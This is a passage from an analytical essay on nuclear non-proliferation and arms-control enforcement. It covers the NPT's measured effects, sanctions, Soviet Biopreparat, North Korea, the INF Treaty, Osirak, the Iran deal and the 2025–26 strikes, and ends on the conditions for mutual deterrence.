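The bargain is openly unequal, and Article VI sets no deadline for disarmament. The world's nuclear arsenals have shrunk by more than four-fifths since 1986, but mostly because Washington and Moscow retired weapons under agreements with each other or by choice. The five recognised nuclear powers have never negotiated together on abolishing their arsenals. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, argues in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (2026) that none of them can credibly claim to be meeting its Article VI obligation.

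### Nine states instead of twenty-five

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 had them. Nine have them today. Besides the five nuclear-weapon states the NPT recognises, these are India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which left it in 2003. *Durable Institution Under Fire*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, cites research finding that more than 30 states have explored acquiring nuclear weapons.

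A forecast is weak evidence of what would have happened without the treaty. Kennedy was arguing for a test ban, and he may have overestimated how many governments wanted the bomb enough to pay for it. The record of states inside the treaty looks more impressive. According to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. But the governments most determined to have the bomb had good reason to stay out, so this record may partly reflect who joined.

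Self-selection affects any simple comparison of treaty members and outsiders, because countries that don't want the bomb are more likely to join. Suppose that 80 of 100 countries have no interest in the bomb and 20 want it. All 80 join the treaty, as do five of the 20, but the treaty changes no country's plans. All 15 outsiders then pursue the bomb, compared with five of the 85 members, or 6 per cent. The comparison would suggest that the treaty had a large effect, even though it had none.

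In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to separate the effect of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) from the circumstances that lead countries to join it. Of 13 earlier statistical studies that they reviewed, six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant link. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains that they treated each country in each year as one observation. They estimated how likely each country was to have ratified the treaty, given its circumstances, and then matched members with non-members that were about equally likely to have joined. If two countries are otherwise alike and only one is a member, a difference in their behaviour is more plausibly due to the treaty.

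In the matched sample, countries outside the NPT had an estimated 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, almost six times the 1.14 per cent chance for members. This is the best statistical evidence that the treaty works, and Fuhrmann and Lupu found that an unmeasured factor would have to be quite large to reverse the result.

Such a factor could still exist, because the method can match countries only on things researchers can observe, and a government that wants the bomb has reason to hide it. There have also been few nuclear programmes, many of them secret, so reclassifying a handful of cases can change a study's findings. CSIS concludes that the question may be impossible to settle with statistics, because nobody can assign countries to the treaty at random. The comparison may also understate the treaty's effect, since a country outside the treaty may feel less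 need for a bomb when its neighbours have joined.

Peh and Park (2026), in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, argue that the NPT and the IAEA should be judged by whether they expose violators, as well as by how many bombs the treaty prevented, because neither can enforce anything. By the first measure, even North Korea was partly a success, because inspectors found discrepancies in its account long before it left the treaty. A country's refusal to join can also be revealing, as India's was. Exposing violators is a fair way to assess an inspection agency, but it is not enough for a treaty meant to stop an irreversible act.

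### Sanctions that nobody had to impose

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that the threat of sanctions works best on governments that never start a nuclear programme, so the record of imposed sanctions is misleading. Governments have often imposed sanctions on countries with nuclear programmes, and the programmes have usually continued. After Congress passed laws in the late 1970s that made American sanctions credible, governments that depended on the United States for trade or protection had reason not to build the bomb because they could expect a heavy penalty. The governments that went ahead were mostly isolated ones with little to lose, and they did not give in when the sanctions came.

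Similar logic applies to burglar alarms. If most burglars avoid houses with alarms, the few who break into them anyway will be the ones alarms don't deter, and someone who studied only burgled houses would conclude that alarms are useless.

Miller tested the argument on a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000 and a new list of American sanctions, and found that states more dependent on the United States were less likely to start a programme. According to Brown University's profile of Miller, nearly a dozen states began weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have done so since. This timing fits the argument, but it is weak evidence on its own because other things also changed in those years, including the growing membership of the NPT.

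South Korea and Taiwan show how the pressure worked. Both faced dangerous neighbours, relied on American protection and began secret programmes before the threat of sanctions was fully credible. In *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, Miller argues that sanctions can stop an existing programme if its government depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of punishment. Taiwan ratified the NPT in 1970 and worked towards a bomb anyway, though the treaty did allow American officials to object that it had broken a commitment. Washington forced Taiwan to cut back in the 1970s, and to shut down a second effort in 1988 after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected to the United States.

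The threat also depended on the United States' other priorities. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's help. The defence secretary, Harold Brown, said that the United States still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being". Pakistan built its bomb, and American officials then concentrated on persuading it not to test or display the weapon, as they had done with Israel and South Africa.

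### Why the superpowers worked together

In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Coe and Vaynman argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) worked because the two superpowers colluded. Few governments would have feared American pressure if they could have turned to Moscow. Scholars had usually described the NPT either as a grand bargain that most states accept willingly or as a cartel that the nuclear powers impose on everyone else. Coe and Vaynman think it has to be both, because the superpowers have to coerce some states but can do so only if most of the others comply without coercion.

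A simple example, which is not from their article, shows why. Suppose stopping the spread of nuclear weapons is worth 20 to each superpower, coercing one state costs 3, and 30 states could build a bomb. Coercing all of them would cost 90, more than twice what the two superpowers would gain together. If 20 comply willingly, coercing the other ten costs 30. Neither superpower would do that alone, but both gain if they split the cost. They still gain with 13 holdouts, but with 14 the cost to each is 21, and both do better to give up. A non-proliferation system can therefore seem stable until shortly before it collapses.

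On this theory, the superpowers learned to cooperate after each saw that an ally with its own bomb was harder to control. France built a bomb and then left NATO's military command in 1966, and China broke with the Soviet Union at about the time of its first test. Coe and Vaynman also found support for their theory in how Washington and Moscow reacted when states refused to join the NPT or broke its rules. They conclude that the treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons.

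The historian Leopoldo Nuti doubts that France and China explain so much of the superpowers' cooperation on the treaty. In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), he gives more weight to Soviet fear of a nuclear-armed West Germany and to the superpowers' growing ability to destroy each other, which made both want to stabilise Europe. Both accounts make the superpowers' cooperation central to the treaty.

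### Alliances and lack of interest

Some states might have stayed non-nuclear without any treaty. West Germany, Japan and South Korea could all have built a bomb, but they had less need for one as long as they trusted the United States to protect them. In the same forum, the historian Hal Brands asks how much of their restraint came from the American promise and how much from the American troops stationed in those countries. South Korea's case suggests the troops mattered, because its secret nuclear weapons programme followed President Nixon's decision to withdraw about 20,000 of them.

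Alliances and the treaty were not really separate causes. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975, under foreign pressure, while it was secretly running a weapons programme. The United States then used its influence as an ally to stop South Korea from buying a reprocessing plant. The threat of losing American protection had made South Korea want a bomb, and it also gave Washington the means to prevent one. A protector can restrain an ally this way only if the ally cannot easily replace it.

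Other governments lost interest in nuclear weapons. Sweden spent years preparing to build a bomb, but decided in the 1960s that it would cost too much and make the country less safe, and signed the NPT in 1968. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them as the threats on its borders faded, and joined the treaty in 1991. The NPT gave both governments a way to prove that they had given up the bomb, though it did not cause either decision.

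Most of the nearly 190 members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that have not built nuclear weapons probably lacked interest in them, and many could not have built them anyway. The restraint of the few dozen capable states is harder to explain. For those most tempted to build a bomb, American protection and pressure seem to have mattered more than the treaty's text. Fuhrmann and Lupu's result still suggests that membership itself had an effect, though probably a smaller one than the raw sixfold gap between members and non-members.

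### The 2026 Review Conference

The NPT's members meet about every five years to review it. The latest conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the main obstacle was a sentence stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. American diplomats insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear sites under IAEA safeguards. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the text forward because there was no consensus. The United States had blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on banning weapons of mass destruction from the Middle East, and Russia had blocked it in 2022 over a Ukrainian nuclear power station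 that its army occupied.

Viet called a third failed review conference "disastrous", but the failure changed no state's legal obligations, as the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, pointed out in the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Review conferences have failed before without states leaving the treaty. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) still calls the NPT's record in limiting the number of nuclear states impressive.

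The drafting shows more about the treaty's health than the final failure does. The five recognised nuclear powers, who agreed on little else, worked together to remove specific commitments on disarmament. Earlier drafts mentioned a successor to New START, a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, and a halt to producing bomb material, but the final text called only for "constructive dialogue". The other members kept language supporting a ban on nuclear tests, despite American opposition. A paragraph on North Korea's weapons was dropped, apparently because Russia objected, and its removal angered South Korea and Japan.

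If Coe and Vaynman are right, the loss of the paragraph on North Korea is the worst sign, because their theory requires the great powers to act together against violators. In 2026 those powers were cooperating mainly to protect their own arsenals. Chatham House contrasts this with the 1985 conference, when Washington and Moscow set aside their quarrels and reached consensus even though nuclear stockpiles were near their peak and Israel had recently bombed an Iraqi reactor under safeguards. The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours a restrained foreign policy, argued in January 2026 that the two powers still have good reason to cooperate, but that the chance may not last.

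### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention treats states much more equally than the NPT does, because it bans biological weapons for all its members, including the great powers. But it has no inspectors. A state that suspects a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. The Soviet Union, one of the convention's three depositary governments, could therefore veto an investigation of itself.

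The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty required it to. President Nixon's government saw little military need for them because it had nuclear weapons, so it sacrificed little. Soviet leaders, by contrast, secretly approved a large expansion of their programme in 1973, the year after they signed the Biological Weapons Convention. They set up Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian medicines and vaccines business. It grew to employ tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. Some of those in charge believed that the United States had only pretended to give up its weapons and was secretly running a programme too.

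The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975, but the Soviet weapons program that violated it continued until at least 1992. In April 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, near a military laboratory. The United States blamed an accident involving illegal weapons work, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists thought the Soviet explanation might be true. No outsiders could inspect the laboratory. After the Soviet Union collapsed, a team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, which meant that the anthrax had come through the air.

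Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme from a defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and fled to Britain in 1989. The United States and Britain privately pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about it, and in January 1991 a British and American team visited four sites. The visitors saw equipment that made little sense for civilian work, while their hosts evaded questions and denied having a weapons programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992 and ordered it to stop.

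Ordinary safeguards would have struggled to find Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme. Bacteria that double every half hour multiply a millionfold in ten hours, so even a tiny missing sample matters, and the same fermentation tanks can make vaccines or weapons. Between 1995 and 2001, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have created an inspection body. The United States rejected it, arguing that it would not catch determined cheats and would expose the secrets of American companies and defence laboratories. Both objections had some force, but Biopreparat shows that a weapons programme can go undetected under a ban without inspections.

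The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention comes closest to combining inspections with a ban that applies equally to all members. By 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. Syria joined in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons against its own people, but these attacks did not give it a decisive advantage over any other state, and its enemies could still respond.

The nuclear-armed states can also tolerate some cheating under the NPT, because a new entrant with one bomb may deter an invasion but cannot dominate countries that have hundreds or thousands. The armed states can also threaten or protect the unarmed ones, and most of the treaty's success came from using that power on countries that did not yet have the weapon. If all the great powers had stayed at zero nuclear weapons, as the planners of 1946 hoped, the first to cheat would have had a monopoly. No treaty has yet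 kept equal rivals at zero under those conditions.

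## What happens after a violation is detected

In 1992 IAEA inspectors found that North Korea had made more plutonium than it admitted. Other governments had 14 years to respond before North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006, but they never found a response that made it stop. Fred Iklé had worried about this problem three decades before the inspectors' finding, when most writers on arms control were still debating how to detect secret tests.

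### Iklé's argument

Iklé (1960) argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that the risk of detection will not deter a government unless it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains from a violation. He considered the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures to restore the balance that would have existed without an agreement, and harsher measures that go further.

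Fred Iklé warned in a 1961 article that a violator might "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". A government can discourage a reaction by threatening war, circumvent sanctions by finding new trading partners, and absorb them by letting its people go hungry. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts 2001) reports that Iklé expected little from world opinion because people forget quickly. He thought sanctions would work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and that the injured country might overlook a violation to protect policies it cared about more.

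Threatening only to restore the old balance is a weak deterrent. A government caught cheating ends up no worse off than if it had complied, and one that escapes detection keeps its gain. Iklé summed up the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". The compliance inequality, *s* ≤ (*r* − *p*)/(*W* − *p*), gives the same result. If the other side only restores the old balance, *p* equals *r* and the highest tolerable chance of success is zero. Even a 1 per cent chance of success would then make cheating worthwhile, ignoring its monetary cost. Deterrence therefore needs measures that leave the violator worse off, but Iklé warned that these would also burden the injured country through higher military spending and a greater risk of an arms race.

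### Who has to agree to a response

A single government controls only some of the possible responses, and a violator can work on everyone whose consent the others need.

| Response | Who has to agree | How a violator can blunt it |
|---|---|---|
| Formal finding that a state has broken its safeguards agreement | A majority on the IAEA's 35-member board | Dispute the evidence or offer partial access |
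| Sanctions by one country or a group | Each government that takes part | Trade with countries that stay out |
| UN sanctions | Nine of the Security Council's 15 members, with no permanent member voting against | Win over one permanent member |
| Matching or outbuilding the violator | The injured government, its legislature and any allies that would host the weapons | Encourage opposition in the host countries |
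| Leaving the treaty | The injured government, usually after three or six months' notice | Welcome the end of its own obligations |
| Military attack | The attacking government and, under the UN Charter, the Security Council, except in self-defence | Bury or hide the targets, or threaten to retaliate |

In January 1992 Security Council members declared that the spread of weapons of mass destruction threatened international peace, and promised to act on violations that the IAEA reported. But the members seldom face the same danger. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states took little interest in Iraq's. Some governments also doubted American evidence, partly because Washington had failed to prove its 1980s accusation that the Soviet Union and its allies were using chemical and biological weapons in Asia.

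Iraq shows how a violator can exploit these differences. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) cites American investigators who concluded that Saddam Hussein had tried to buy support from French, Russian and Chinese officials with vouchers for Iraqi oil. Iraq also raised an estimated $11 billion during the 1990s through UN-approved trade and smuggling.

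A state can also leave the NPT legally. Article X lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if it says that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. A state could build enrichment plants under inspection, give notice, and finish a bomb outside the treaty. Three months would leave time for some responses if the state waits until the notice expires before starting work on the bomb. The Carnegie Endowment has proposed a Security Council resolution making clear that a state remains responsible for violations it committed as a member, even after it withdraws.

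### North Korea, 1992 to 2006

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, reportedly because the Soviet Union made this a condition for selling it power reactors. It took more than six years to bring its safeguards agreement into force, although the treaty allowed only 18 months. In May 1992 it declared about 90 grams of plutonium and said all of it came from a single reprocessing run in 1990.

Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, describes the evidence that contradicted North Korea's account. The agency's analysis pointed to several reprocessing runs, and the nuclear waste did not match the plutonium. The undeclared amount might have been grams or kilograms. American satellite photographs then showed two buildings, disguised with trees and other camouflage, of a type that normally stores nuclear waste. Samples from them could have shown how much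 plutonium North Korea had separated, but it called the buildings military installations and refused to let inspectors in.

In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection, and within weeks North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the NPT. The IAEA's board reported the breach to the Security Council, which voted 13 to 0, with China and Pakistan abstaining, to "invite" North Korea to comply. On 11 June, one day before the withdrawal took effect, American negotiators persuaded North Korea to suspend it.

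In May 1994 North Korea unloaded its reactor's fuel so hastily that inspectors could no longer reconstruct the reactor's history, which would have helped them work out how much plutonium it had made. The United States proposed sanctions, and North Korea repeated that they would mean war. Koch and colleagues report that American officials considered diplomatic, economic and military responses and found none that was both effective and acceptable. Military action could have killed hundreds of thousands of people, and few allies supported even sanctions.

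Former president Jimmy Carter then flew to Pyongyang, and in October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea promised to freeze its reactors and reprocessing plant under IAEA monitoring, and eventually to dismantle them. In return the United States arranged deliveries of fuel oil and two modern power reactors, worth about $4 billion. Inspectors would have to wait at least five years to see the suspected waste stores.

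The freeze limited the danger, though critics said that Washington was paying North Korea to stop doing something it should never have started. According to Fischer, North Korea was building a larger reactor, due for completion in 1995, that could have produced enough plutonium for five to ten warheads a year. If it had finished the reactor on time and run it at full capacity until 2002, it could have had enough for 35 to 70. Sanctions may have helped too, since Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, credited them with helping to bring North Korea to an agreement.

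In October 2002 American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a separate programme to enrich uranium for weapons. The United States and its partners stopped the oil deliveries. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, North Korea started cutting the agency's seals and disabling its cameras on 22 December, ordered the inspectors out five days later, and left the NPT on 11 January 2003. It argued that it had served all but one day of its notice period in 1993, but the other members never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid. The Security Council expressed its "concern" in April and imposed sanctions in October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test.

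Inspectors detected the violation almost immediately because North Korea cut the seals while they were still in the country. Other governments then had nearly four years to respond before the test, but the useful part of that period was probably much shorter. North Korea claimed to have finished extracting the plutonium from its stored fuel by the middle of 2003, and after that nobody planning an attack could be sure where the plutonium was. In Iklé's terms, North Korea discouraged a military response in 1994 and absorbed the milder penalties that remained after 2002.

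### The INF Treaty, 2014 to 2019

A treaty between two powerful rivals should be easier to enforce, because each can respond in kind without a committee's approval. The United States had that option when Russia broke the INF Treaty, but took years to use it.

On-site inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, after the parties had destroyed their missiles. In the House Armed Services Committee's *Russian Violations of the INF Treaty* (2015), witnesses and members cited press reports that Russian violations began in 2008, that American officials thought by late 2011 that a violation was likely, and that they told their NATO allies in January 2014. In July 2014 the State Department formally found that Russia had tested a ground-launched cruise missile with a forbidden range. Russia denied it.

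At the committee's hearing that month, none of the three witnesses wanted to leave the treaty at once. Stephen Rademaker, a former State Department official, thought that leaving would benefit Moscow, which had complained for years that China and other neighbours could have such missiles while Russia could not. He wanted Russia to take the blame for ending the treaty. Steven Pifer, a former ambassador, pointed out that new American missiles would matter only if allies near Russia agreed to host them, which he thought very unlikely. Jim Thomas, a defence analyst, wanted to prepare new missiles anyway as a bargaining tool.

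Acton (2014), in *How to Respond to Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, thought there were better responses than leaving arms control treaties. *How to Respond to Russian Violations of the INF Treaty*, published by War on the Rocks, argued that cancelling the treaty was not in America's interest, but that a timely response had to deny the violator any benefit. The United States did not manage this. The Obama administration was considering economic and military responses in 2015, but Koch and colleagues found that it took no action, at least publicly. By 2017 American officials were saying that Russia had deployed the prohibited missile. President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty, which ended on 2 August 2019. Sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched missile that the treaty would have banned.

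Russia therefore kept its missile and lost a treaty that it already disliked, so being caught left it little worse off. The United States could wait because it had many other nuclear weapons and the missile mainly threatened its allies. It could not have waited if deploying the missile had been enough to decide the contest.

Patience can work when the violation is slow and visible. The United States discovered the Krasnoyarsk radar in 1983, demanded for six years that the Soviet Union dismantle it, and kept to the ABM Treaty in the meantime. Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in September 1989. Of the four violations Koch and colleagues studied, only this one ended peacefully in compliance, and it might have ended differently without a new Soviet leader. They think the outcome usually depends most on how much each side cares. Germany cared more about rearming in the 1920s than Britain and France cared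 about stopping it.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), the American think tank that also published this study, argues that Washington avoids acting on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. That may explain the slow response before 2018. But Koch and colleagues acknowledge that they chose only cases in which somebody had cheated, so their sample leaves out governments that complied because they feared the response. Miller thinks studies of sanctions overlook these governments too.

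### The bombing of Osirak

A government that distrusts both inspections and sanctions may decide to destroy a plant on its own. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, before it started running. Iraq was a member of the NPT, and the IAEA had reported no violation. The raid was a preventive attack, meaning a use of force to stop a rival from gaining a capability it does not yet have. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, argued that Iraq would use the reactor to make bombs, and that attacking after it started would spread radioactive fallout over Baghdad. The Security Council unanimously condemned the raid.

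The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, using Iraqi sources, concluded in a 2011 article that Iraq had no organised weapons programme before the raid, and that the raid led Saddam Hussein to start one in secret. The raid also forced his scientists to take a slower and more difficult technical route. In her judgment, this programme, which IAEA inspectors missed, had by 1991 brought Iraq to the threshold of being able to make a nuclear weapon.

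Defenders of Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor reply that Iraq had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Dick Cheney, the US defence secretary during the Gulf War, thanked the general who had commanded Israel's air force in 1981 for making that war easier. If Saddam would have sought a bomb anyway, the raid may have usefully delayed him by years. But Iraq would have found it hard to make much plutonium in the reactor with IAEA inspectors and French technicians nearby. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence suggests that the raid delayed one route to a bomb and strengthened Iraq's resolve to find another. The programme ended only after the Gulf War.

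### Iran's 2015 deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. It agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, to keep no more than 300 kg of uranium gas at that level, and to run only about 5,000 first-generation centrifuges at its main plant. It also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, and to a procedure for settling disputes over access to suspicious sites within 24 days.

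American negotiators wanted Iran's breakout time to stay above a year for at least ten years, up from two or three months. These limits raised it above a year because, by the earlier calculation, a plant with a capacity of 5,000 separative work units a year needs 13 months to break out if it starts from natural uranium. Iran's permitted stock contained only about 200 kg of uranium, less than a quarter of the amount that would shorten this to 3.6 months.

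The negotiators also found a way around the Security Council veto. If a party complained that Iran was seriously breaking the deal, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so a veto would restore the sanctions instead of blocking them. This "snapback" dealt with part of Iklé's problem, because the Council had agreed on the response before anyone cheated.

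The Iran nuclear deal failed because President Trump withdrew in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the limits. Opponents in Congress had thought that the deal left many opportunities for cheating, and some of its limits were due to expire after ten or 15 years, but neither problem caused the failure. Iran's main remedy for the American withdrawal was to stop complying as well. It began exceeding the limits in 2019, stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and started enriching to 60 per cent that April. In 2022 it removed many of the agency's cameras.

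By June 2025 the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. By that estimate, Iran had enough for about nine bombs, and the uranium for each needed only days of further enrichment. Iran has long denied that it wants a nuclear weapon.

### The strikes and the missing uranium

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations. The same day Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and the agency planned to inspect it on 13 June. Israel started bombing Iran that morning, and the United States joined nine days later. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

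Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three Iranian enrichment plants known to be operating. Inspectors had visited Iranian sites almost daily before the attacks, but Iran has not let them back into any of the bombed plants. In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany started the snapback procedure, and UN sanctions returned a month later, but Russia and China refused to recognise them.

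Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the most intense fighting wound down in April. In June the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, then said inspections would go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, over Chinese and Russian objections. By November inspectors had returned only to the undamaged Bushehr power station.

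The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* describes the confidential report that the IAEA sent to its members on 13 November. The agency could not verify the location or condition of the 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium, or locate 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium. Grossi wrote that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge of the highly enriched uranium more than a year earlier, and could not confirm that Iran had diverted none of its declared material. In June he had mentioned a "widespread impression" that the stockpile was still near Isfahan, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

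A gap in the record can leave doubts even after inspectors return. Suppose Iran showed them 400 kg of its 441 kg of enriched uranium and said bombing had destroyed the rest. The missing 41 kg would contain almost 25 kg of uranium-235, enough for a first nuclear weapon by the IAEA's measure. Inspectors would have to search rubble and tunnels for traces of it, and might never settle the question.

### Did force help?

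The case for the June 2025 strikes on Iran is that it could have produced material for several bombs within weeks, and can no longer do so in the plants that made its uranium. To use its stockpile of enriched uranium, Iran would have to dig out or move the containers, enrich the uranium further, turn it into metal and build a weapon, while American and Israeli intelligence services watched for signs of each step. In the weeks after the strikes, American estimates of the delay ranged from a few months to about two years. The strikes also showed other governments that getting close to building a bomb can bring an attack.

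The surviving uranium weakens this case because most of the enrichment work on it is already done. If Iran had a hidden workshop with only a hundred good centrifuges, it could enrich enough for one bomb in about six weeks and for all nine in just over a year. Nobody outside Iran can now say with confidence that there is no such workshop. Outside knowledge had been shrinking since Iran restricted inspections in 2021, and it shrank far more after the bombing.

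Iran blames the attackers for the disruption. Its ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, said that holding Iran responsible would reverse cause and effect, according to Iranian state television's report *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (Press TV, 2026). Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said on 29 November that Iran had built sites underground because of the threat of attack. The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026) reports his demand that the agency condemn the strikes before demanding inspections. Savage Minds' *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff* notes that Iranian officials also claim that Grossi has passed sensitive information to Israel and the United States, and that inspections during the war would help to choose targets.

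The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026) argues that the NPT has no clause suspending inspections until the IAEA issues a political statement. It adds that Iran accumulated far more highly enriched uranium than it could plausibly need for civilian purposes, and that a government with nothing to hide would gain protection from openness.

The legal point is strong. The claim about protection is harder to defend, because the plants that inspectors visited almost daily were among the first targets. This does not prove that IAEA data guided the bombing. Western intelligence services had followed the main plants for years, and Western leaders publicly revealed the underground plant at Fordow in 2009, before any inspector had visited it. But military action followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months, according to The Business Times. The United States has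 also offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, and Grossi had to assure Iran that his inspectors would protect confidential information. Any government in Iran's position would hesitate to show inspectors where its remaining uranium is, whether or not it wanted a bomb.

The two readings of the strikes concern different parts of the timely-detection test, *D* + *R* ≤ *B*. The strikes lengthened both *B*, the time Iran needs to build a bomb, and *D*, the time others would take to notice. If *B* rose from three months to twelve and *D* rose from a few days to eleven months, other governments would have one month to respond instead of nearly three, even though Iran was further from a bomb. If *D* rose only to four months, they would have eight months. Nobody outside Iran knows which example is closer to the truth, so it is too early to call the strikes a success or a failure.

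### Responding before it is too late

If a successful violation is irreversible, other states cannot restore the earlier balance, and a violator with a decisive lead may be able to resist any later punishment. Other states can stop the violation only between its detection and its completion. If the violator needs six more months to finish, sanctions that take a year to hurt its economy cannot stop it in time, although the threat of them may still discourage a state from starting.

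Governments can save time by agreeing on responses in advance. Koch and colleagues recommend that the United States identify likely violations before it signs a treaty and decide as far as possible how it would respond to each. Snapback put the response into the agreement itself. But a quick response can punish a state that has already disarmed, as the 2003 invasion of Iraq did. The quickest measures should therefore be easy to reverse, such as halting work at the suspect site while inspectors investigate. A military attack is quick but hard to reverse, and if it misses part of the programme, inspectors may lose track of what is left.

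Inspection data must also not be used to choose targets. In Coe and Vaynman's model, inspections become unacceptable when they improve the other side's prospects in a conflict too much, and Iran now has a concrete reason to fear this. India and Pakistan have partly addressed the problem with an agreement, signed in 1988, not to attack each other's nuclear installations. Every January they exchange lists of the sites it covers, so each government has a reason to list its sites, although neither inspects the other's.

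A wider treaty could offer similar protection to any site that stays open to inspectors, and withdraw it if the state expels them. This would protect complying states from attack, but it would also protect a state that stockpiled uranium enriched to 60 per cent under inspection, leaving itself a few days of enrichment away from a bomb. Other governments could safely promise this protection only if the treaty also capped stockpiles and enrichment, as the 2015 deal did.

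## Where mutual deterrence stops working

The Security Council took until 2006 to impose sanctions on North Korea, but the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate against an attacker without the Council's agreement. The threat of retaliation probably helped to prevent a war between them, but such threats work only under certain conditions. The superpowers spent decades and a great deal of money meeting those conditions for nuclear weapons, and some other technologies may never meet them.

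### What mutual deterrence requires

Deterrence requires enough weapons to survive a first strike to retaliate. In the 1950s many writers assumed they would. The journalist Richard Rovere imagined a Soviet Union with ten thousand warheads, each on its own missile, facing an America with ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. He thought an attack would still appeal only to "an insane adventurer". Wohlstetter replied in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), the paper behind his 1959 essay, that even if the ten bombers were in very strong shelters at ten different bases, the chance of one surviving would be about one in a million.

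A surviving bomber also had to receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences and destroy targets that the enemy might have sheltered or evacuated. If a bomber had an 80 per cent chance of surviving the attack and the same chance of success at each later stage, it would complete its mission only a third of the time. Wohlstetter added that the enemy could study every stage in advance and attack the weakest.

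The victim also has to know who attacked. Radar and satellites can usually show where a missile came from, so this has been the easiest condition for nuclear forces to meet. Suppose an attacker would gain 20 from an attack and lose 100 from retaliation. The threat of retaliation deters the attacker if it believes there is more than a 20 per cent chance that the victim will identify it and respond.

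Deterrence requires the attacker to believe that the threatened harm outweighs the gain from attacking. In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), Ellsberg cited Wohlstetter's warning that a badly weakened American reply might do less damage than the Soviet Union had suffered in the past. The Soviet Union had lost about 27 million people in the Second World War. Leaders who were losing power or allies could also see continued peace as very bad.

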